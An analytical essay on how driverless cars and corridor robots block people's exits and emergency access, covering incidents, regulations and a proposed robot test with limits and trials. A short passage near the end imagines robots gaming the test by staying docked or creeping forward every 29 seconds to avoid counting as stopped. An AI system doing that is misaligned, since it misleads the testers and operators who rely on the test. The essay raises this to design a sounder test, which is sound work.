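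*Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body-camera video of a deputy constable driving an empty Waymo out of crews' way after a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats. On 4 July 2026, several Waymos ran out of battery in San Francisco's holiday traffic and had to be towed.

Driverless cars sometimes fail to stop when they should. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Designing cars to stop less readily could therefore clear some streets but send more cars into emergency scenes.

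### How often does it happen?

Nobody can yet give a reliable per-mile rate for how often driverless cars block emergency crews. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, but no count of obstructions covers the same cars and period. Companies have had to report crashes for years, but the DMV learned about stranded cars mainly from social media and the news.

The available counts also measure different things. Elias told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026 that his department had 31 internal reports. This can't be the total since driverless cars arrived, because the department had already written about 55 by August 2023. By this spring, Austin had logged 248 incidents since 2023, but that figure includes collisions and near misses, and the city doesn't verify the reports.

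A rate per mile would also hide how the stops cluster. If the 1,593 stops during the blackout had been spread evenly over those 61.5 million miles, there would have been about one every 39,000 miles, and few people would have noticed. They were a serious problem because they happened together, while the city's traffic lights were out.

California's new rules, which took effect in April 2026, should produce better data. Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or on railway tracks. But a stop counts only if a person has to retrieve the car or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The Waymos that lined up in Austin moved after a call to remote staff, so similar cars in California might not appear in the data. Most of the stops in the blackout might not count either, since the cars eventually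 completed their trips.

### What governments have done

On 8 July 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers therefore can't defend a stopped car by saying it was only following its safety procedure. NHTSA also rejected the description of emergency scenes as rare "edge cases".

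NHTSA's letter sets no limit on how long a car may block a crew. NHTSA asked developers to meet by the end of July to present their solutions and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that didn't address significant safety problems. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* points out that the agency specified no penalties. NHTSA has also started work on national competency standards for automated driving, which might eventually include a time limit. A separate bill in Congress would set national rules on hotlines and training, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

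Texas requires driverless car companies to be authorised and to file a plan telling emergency crews how to contact the company and remove a car. As of February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page listed 18 plans, more than a fire crew is likely to remember. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) began enforcing the authorisation system in June. But it can restrict or suspend a company for dangerous operation only if a car is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) gives police officers the same standard.

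Under this threshold, an obstruction matters only for the injury it leads to. Blocking an ambulance could meet it if the patient was likely to die or suffer lasting damage, but the car on Nueces Street probably wouldn't, since the ambulance found another route. Austin can't cover such cases with its own rule, because state law forbids cities to regulate driverless cars.

Since July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company then has two minutes to pass the order on to its cars. The two-minute limit covers only sending the order, so a car could receive it on time and still be in the street ten minutes later. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or hours without suspending its permit. Police can issue a notice when a car breaks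 a traffic rule, but the notice carries no set penalty.

Another law, SB 1246, was signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will have to send a technician immediately when a car is obstructing traffic or emergency access, or when an emergency official asks for one. According to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) page, a court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each failure to do so. It can also impose up to $10,000 for each car still interfering with an emergency more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

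Suppose a car blocks a street at 2:00. The crew try hand signals, then the remote assistant, and request a technician at 2:10. If the car moves at 2:39, it has blocked the street for 39 minutes, but only the 29 minutes after the request count, so the larger penalty doesn't apply. The penalty would have applied to the 40-minute ambulance delay in the blackout only if someone had requested a technician within the first ten minutes. The incident on Nueces Street would have been far below the limit.

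Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a draft that gave companies five minutes to clear an obstructing car that could still drive and 30 minutes for one that couldn't. The places to be cleared included emergency access routes and ramps for disabled people. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* analysis, a draft rule requiring technicians to arrive within 10 minutes was relaxed to 20 minutes in 90% of cases. The final law leaves arrival times to DMV guidelines.

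The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the bill's rules were rigid and departed from performance-based regulation. The objection is fair for the fixed ratio of remote staff to cars, which the legislature also dropped. It is weaker for the five-minute limit, because the time a car takes to clear the road is a measure of performance, and companies could have chosen how to meet the limit.

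San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan proposed a fee to recover the city's costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or triggers a false emergency report. The city attorney was drafting the proposal in July 2026. It is usually described as a fine, but a fee based on costs might be small for a short delay, even if that delay mattered a great deal to a patient.

| Measure | What it looks at | Time limit |
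|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's letter | Entering scenes, blocking crews, recognising lights and flares | None |
| Texas law | Serious bodily injury, actual or likely | None |
| California rules in force | Answering crews; passing on orders to leave an area | 30 seconds; 2 minutes |
| California law from 2028 | Interference after a request for a technician | 30 minutes |
| San Francisco's proposed fee | Impeding a response or causing a false report | None announced |

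### Do the companies' remedies work?

Remote staff can often get a car moving, as they did in Austin, but remote help fails when many cars need it at once, as it did during the blackout. Its quality may also differ between companies. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated these operations, told NHTSA that policies and qualifications for remote staff vary widely. From 2028, California companies will have to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they expect, so the capacity required will depend on how severe an event they plan for.

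Closing the area around an emergency to driverless cars could prevent obstructions before they happen. Austin expected companies to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) from a major emergency. On the night of the shooting, the closed zone was set up late and was much smaller than that.

Emergency crews can also move a car themselves, as the officers in Austin and Dallas did. This works if they can get in quickly, but the officer at the grass fire took half an hour. It also takes someone away from the emergency. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials and Waymo agree that the companies rely too much on crews to remove disabled cars. Some future robotaxis won't have a steering wheel, so SB 1246 requires remote staff to be able to either put such cars in neutral so crews can push them, or move them as the crews direct.

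The most useful ability would be following a police officer's hand signals, since an officer can usually see where a car needs to go. An Austin police lieutenant said the cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". His department has noted this problem since July 2023.

Waymo has updated its software to handle blackouts better, but nobody has published results that compare obstructions before and after the update. Officials disagree about the trend. In April 2026, San Francisco's head of emergency management told NHTSA that she was seeing "backsliding", according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. In July, the city's mayor said he had seen improvements over the previous couple of years. Neither gave figures, and both could be right if the cars improved until 2025 and then got worse.

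### Getting out of a stopped car

Passengers can also lose options when a driverless car stops. Since 2018, California has required driverless cars to have a link that lets passengers talk to a remote operator. The link helps passengers who are confused or frightened, but unlike a workplace exit door, it works only if someone else responds. During the blackout, even emergency dispatchers had trouble getting an answer.

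The 2026 changes described by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation deal with emergency crews and add nothing about how passengers get out. SB 1246 lets an emergency official have certain cars switched off and kept in place, but it doesn't require anyone to check first whether the people inside can leave.

Passengers may not be able to leave an immobilised car safely even if its doors are unlocked. California defines an immobilised car as one stopped in an active traffic lane, so a passenger who gets out may have to step into traffic. A wheelchair user may not be able to get out at all without a kerb or a ramp. Companies must report details of each immobilisation, but they don't have to say whether anyone was inside or how long passengers took to reach the pavement.

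Keeping driverless cars away from an emergency can also prevent people from using them to leave. The Waymo on Nueces Street was on its way to pick up someone who had hailed it after the shooting. A working 1,000-foot zone would have kept the car out of the ambulance's way, but the passenger would have had to walk to the edge of the zone or find another way out. Ambulances should still come first, but someone who can't walk that far would need the police or another driver to get them out.

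## How could the criterion become a test that a robot passes or fails?

California's rules for driverless cars set limits in seconds and minutes, so a regulator with the call records can check whether a company kept to them. A test for robots near doors and corridors needs limits that are as easy to check. Before choosing the numbers, a designer has to decide whether a robot may exceed them to complete its task. A hard limit rules this out, while a penalty such as AUP's allows it if the task is valuable enough.

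### A penalty can be outbid

Suppose a robot is delivering supplies to an occupied room. It can unload in the room's only doorway, which blocks the door for two minutes, or wait for a bay further along the corridor to become free. Unloading in the doorway earns the full value of the delivery, R. Waiting makes the delivery late, so it earns 0.8R. The designer subtracts 1 for each minute the robot blocks the door.

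| Value of the delivery (R) | Unload in the doorway (R − 2) | Wait (0.8R) | Penalised robot | Robot forbidden to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | Waits | Waits |
| 20 | 18 | 16 | Blocks the door | Waits |
| 500 | 498 | 400 | Blocks the door | Waits |

The penalised robot blocks the door whenever R is above 10. A penalty ten times as large only moves that point to 100.

The robot in the last column solves a constrained Markov decision process. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines this as an ordinary reward problem with a second running total, for costs, that has to stay within a budget α:

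maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ α

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and cₜ is the cost, such as the time the robot spends blocking a door. If α is 0, the robot must never enter a state that has a cost.

A budget above 0 limits only the average per delivery, so it is much weaker than it looks. Ignoring discounting, a budget of half a minute per delivery lets the robot block the door for two minutes on one delivery in four, and it would choose the most valuable deliveries. The same budget lets it shut someone in for two hours once every 240 deliveries. A test should therefore limit each obstruction separately.

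Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for requirements meant to be non-negotiable. Their arguments are about training neural networks but also apply here. One is that there may be no penalty weight that produces the best behaviour a rule permits. Suppose a rule allows a robot to block a door for one minute, and the robot gains 3 by unloading there for one minute and 10 by unloading for two. No penalty makes it stay for exactly one minute. It stays for two if the penalty is below 5 per minute, and it doesn't unload there at all if the penalty is above 5.

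Ramirez and colleagues also argue that hard limits make engineers easier to hold accountable, because changing a limit from one minute to five visibly changes the rule, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like tuning the system. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, so a designer could use a hard limit on blocking exits and a penalty for making people walk round the robot.

A hard limit can also forbid actions that most people would accept, such as blocking a door for two minutes while delivering a drug to a patient in cardiac arrest. The hospital can write an exception for this case in advance, specifying the cargo and who may invoke the exception, so that the robot doesn't have to judge how important the delivery is.

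### When every action breaks the limit

A robot cannot always meet a budget of zero. If it is halfway along a corridor too narrow for anyone to pass it, and wheelchair users come in from both ends, it will obstruct somebody whatever it does. A budget of zero can also rule out every trip, since a robot that drives through doorways always has some small chance of breaking down in one.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a way around this problem by defining a hard limit as the lowest cost that any course of action can achieve, which researchers usually take to be zero. Under this definition, the robot in the corridor should head for whichever end it can clear sooner, even though the person there has to back out.

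It would be better not to enter the corridor, and runtime safety filters can help with that. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common type works. The designer lists failure states, such as touching a wall. A program then works backwards to find every state from which the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding failure, even with its best steering. The robot follows its ordinary plan until it reaches the edge of that region, where the filter takes over and steers it away.

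Their robot also accepts new failure states in plain language. Someone can tell it to avoid the area inside some caution tape, and a vision-language model finds the tape in the camera image. A caretaker could mark a fire door in the same way, but the filter would then keep the robot out of the doorway, even though it only needs to avoid stopping there. The failure state would have to be something like "in the doorway for more than ten seconds". The filter would then work backwards from that state and let the robot enter only when it could get out on the other side.

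A filter protects a person's way out only if the designer counts blocking it as a failure state. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a robot further from people than from objects. In one test, a person drove the robot towards the wall of a U-shaped corridor, then stopped and left it boxed in. The filter could only hold the robot in the remaining space. That avoids a collision, but a robot held still like this could block somebody's only way out.

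In their proofs of passive friendly safety, Mitsch and colleagues show that the other party always has at least one way to stop in time. A stronger guarantee could follow the same form and prove that the other party always has at least one way out. They also show how to turn their proofs into monitors that run on the robot, which matters because a proof holds only while the world matches the model.

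If prevention fails, the usual fallback is to stop, but stopping can also cause harm. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds but tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. Taking 0.87 seconds to stop reduced the tilt to 5 degrees. They count an abandoned task as safe if it ends in a stable state without harm. Preserving other people's options would also require the robot to leave their way clear.

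If a robot has no permitted action, a reasonable order of priorities is to avoid hitting anyone, then clear any required exit, then keep any remaining obstruction as brief as possible, while calling for help throughout. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes that every limit on a software agent should state where it comes from, what checks it, when, and what happens if the check fails. If the response is to ask a human, the human has to answer before the action becomes irreversible. If a robot may block a doorway for only 30 seconds, a helpdesk that takes a minute to answer is too slow.

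The robot should fail the test even if it chose the best action available in that corridor, because the operator could have kept it out.

### What the test has to fix

Two testers could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it passed unless they had settled six things beforehand. These are possible choices for a robot that works in the corridors of an office or hospital:

| What to fix | Possible choice |
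|---|---|
| Whose options count | Everyone in the corridor or the rooms off it, including people the robot hasn't detected |
| Which options | Leaving the building, and reaching a toilet, a lift, a call point or one's own room |
| Least mobile person assumed | A wheelchair user who needs 0.9 metres and can't use stairs |
| How long a loss may last | No stopping in a required exit; elsewhere, 30 seconds at a time and two minutes per person per day |
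| Which other routes count | Step-free, unlocked and signposted, and at most a minute longer; none for required exits |
| Baseline | The same building with no robots in it |

The numbers are debatable, and a school or a care home might need different ones. The daily total stops a robot from repeatedly delaying the same person. The baseline ensures that a robot in a fleet isn't excused because other robots contributed to the delay.

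Part of the test needs only a floor plan. *Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures* (2015) uses a rule from warehouse robot coordination for choosing stopping places. It defines a valid infrastructure as one where a robot standing at one stopping place never blocks travel between two others. For robots of radius r, a path must connect any two stopping places while staying at least r from the walls and at least 2r from every other stopping place.

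The rule adapts easily to people. If a person needs a radius p, the path has to satisfy:

distance from walls ≥ p, and distance from the centre of every robot stopping place ≥ p + r

For the wheelchair user, p is 0.45 metres, and for a robot 0.6 metres wide, r is 0.3. If the robot touches one wall of a corridor, the corridor must be at least 0.3 + 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.5 metres wide. Because the path avoids every stopping place, it stays open even when robots fill all of them. *Well-Connected Set and Its Application to Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2024) studies how to fit in as many of these stopping places as possible, so the rule needn't waste much space. The rule doesn't cover robots that stop anywhere else, so those need a physical trial.

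### An illustrative trial for a corridor robot

The protocol below is an illustration, not an existing standard. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and the corridor is 1.8 metres wide. One room's only door is a required exit that opens onto the corridor, and there is a bay where robots can wait. A tester uses a wheelchair that needs 0.9 metres of clear width. The wheelchair can pass if the robot is against a wall, which leaves 1.2 metres, but not if the robot is in the middle, which leaves 0.6 metres on each side.

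| Part | What the testers do | The robot fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Run 300 deliveries while people enter and leave at random times | It stops in the doorway, takes over ten seconds to cross it, or delays anyone beyond the limits |
| Fault | Cut the power, the network or the map at random points, including in the doorway | One member of staff can't clear the way within a minute |
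| Fire alarm | Sound the alarm at random points, including mid-doorway | It hasn't cleared the doorway in ten seconds and reached the bay in a minute, or it comes out again |
| Several robots | Run three robots at once, then disable one | They jointly leave the wheelchair user without a route for longer than the limits allow |

The testers first time each journey with no robots present, then subtract that time from the time with robots present to get the delay. If a person gives up on a journey, the run counts as a failure. In some runs the person in the room never tries the door, as would happen if they were asleep, but a sensor on the frame still measures the width of the clear opening.

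Some test runs should be deliberately difficult. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* includes a "never-stopping human", who might be looking at a phone and keeps walking towards the robot. A robot that just stopped and blocked this person's way would fail the run. For the fleet, testers could borrow layouts from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), in which robots meet in a narrow corridor and the number of robots and the corridor's length vary. Testing robots together matters because two robots against opposite walls of this corridor leave 0.6 metres between them, while either one alone would leave 1.2.

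Tsai and colleagues recommend paired tests, in which two runs are identical except for one fact that ought to change what the robot does. For this criterion, testers could give the robot the same job twice, once with a second corridor open and once with it locked. Tsai and colleagues also recommend testing combinations that the developers haven't seen, which makes it harder to build a robot just to pass the test.

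The fault trial is the least satisfactory part. It allows a minute because no design can rule out breakdowns, but in a fire someone could die in that minute. This is a good reason to keep robots out of the only doorway of an occupied room if they can hand over the delivery beside it.

If a robot completes 300 test deliveries without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. At Cleveland Clinic's 4,800 cart movements a day, a 1% rate would mean 48 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once a day there, testers would need about 14,400 deliveries in a row without a failure. The operator therefore has to keep recording obstructions after the robot enters service.

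### Restraint on purpose

Sometimes people want a robot to take an option away. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) ask whether a robot may block or restrain a child or an elderly person. They accept that it would be irresponsible not to use a robot to stop someone walking into heavy traffic, but they worry about who decides what counts as dangerous. A robot allowed to take matches from a child might also take doughnuts to prevent obesity, and they see a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". They also warn that using a robot to keep an older person from going to certain places could amount to imprisonment at home without trial. Human carers must follow legal procedures to restrict someone's liberty.

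In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot that restrains a child from a "dangerous or naughty action". Dangerous actions and naughty ones should fall under different rules. The US federal rule for hospitals, described in University Hospital's *CMS Regulation* (2021), permits restraint only for someone's immediate physical safety and forbids it as discipline or for the convenience of staff. The restraint must end as early as possible. An order to restrain a violent patient needs renewal after at most four hours for an adult and one hour for a child under nine.

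Building codes show how a robot that restrains people would need to release them. The International Code Council allows locked exits in care facilities only where patients' clinical needs require them. According to iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026), these doors must normally unlock if the sprinklers or smoke detectors go off, if the power fails, or if staff press a switch at a place such as the nursing station. The route to an exit can include no more than one such door. Psychiatric units and nurseries guarding against abduction are exempt from these requirements, but all clinical staff must still be able to unlock the doors.

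A robot at a door could also work like a delayed-egress lock, with a countdown of 15 or at most 30 seconds that starts when someone pushes against it.

Applied to robots, these rules suggest the following:

| Case | Who could authorise it | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Gate for a toddler | A parent or carer who is in the home | Any adult can open it by hand |
| Secure ward | A clinician, under an approved emergency plan | Fire detection, power failure, and any clinical staff member |
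| Guard robot at an entrance | Whoever controls the premises, and only for people coming in | It never blocks people on their way out |
| Keeping someone from a hazard | Standing permission for listed hazards, such as traffic | Within seconds, or when a human takes over |

The toddler's gate requires an adult nearby because the child can't get out of a fire alone. On the ward, a lock is usually better than a robot, since a robot that loses power stays where it is. If a hospital uses a robot, staff need to be able to release its wheels.

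People may not accept a guard robot's authority. The 2025 paper *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* reviews experiments on this, and their findings are mixed. Agrawal and Williams found that people obeyed a robot security guard more often when it seemed more human-like, while Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. Anyone who posts a robot at a door should therefore plan for people who ignore it.

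A robot also shouldn't be able to grant itself permission. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping a household robot's protections separate from its tasks, with a record of who may change each one. A guest could ask the robot to fetch something but couldn't lift the homeowner's ban on entering a room. A warning label or the robot's own suspicion could be grounds for concern but couldn't create a rule. The same arrangement would stop a robot from confining someone based on its model's assessment that they are confused.

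English and Northern Irish law has become harder to turn into such a rule. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*, its 2014 decision on when care amounts to a deprivation of liberty, as 39 Essex Chambers reports. The old test asked whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. *AGNI* (2026), a note for judges, says that they must now consider the whole range of factors in each case. The court also held that people who lack the capacity to decide about their care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of liberty. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

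A robot can check whether a door is open, but a named person has to weigh the range of factors that the robot can't. If a resident doesn't push past the robot, it shouldn't treat that as consent.

### Gaming, crowds and people nobody counted

A company could pass the trial with a robot that rarely leaves its dock, so testers should report how many deliveries it completed and how long they took. A robot could also creep forward every 29 seconds to avoid counting as stopped, so the limits apply to the person's delay, not the robot's movement.

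The measurements also have to come from outside the robot, because a robot that mistakes a doorway for open floor won't record that it has blocked the doorway. In Besanson's simulation of purchasing agents, runtime checks prevented every violation of the hard limits when the checks were exact, but violations increased as the checks became less accurate.

Crowds are a harder problem, because cautious robots tend to freeze in them. *TASC* (2026) attributes this to planners that don't model how people make room for a robot. A rule against taking anybody's space would also make robots freeze, but the limits above let people step aside as long as their route reopens in time. A robot can also follow groups that are going its way, as *HiCrowd* does. Above some density, though, a robot that keeps within the limits may make no progress. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* points out gaps in density testing,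 so a certificate should state the highest density in the trial, and the operator should keep the robot out of denser crowds. The objection that this makes robots useless is correct for some places, such as a station corridor after a football match.

The test can also shift obstruction onto people it doesn't count. If a hospital bans robots from public corridors, they will use the service corridors, where porters and cleaners have to get round them. A robot that isn't allowed to wait indoors might wait on the pavement. Even if the test assumes that a wheelchair user needs to get past, it leaves out people on wider mobility scooters and crews with stretchers. The test would catch much of this if it counted everyone on the site, including staff, and covered every place where robots are allowed to stop. The operator would still need to take complaints from people outside the building, because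 a corridor trial can't include them.
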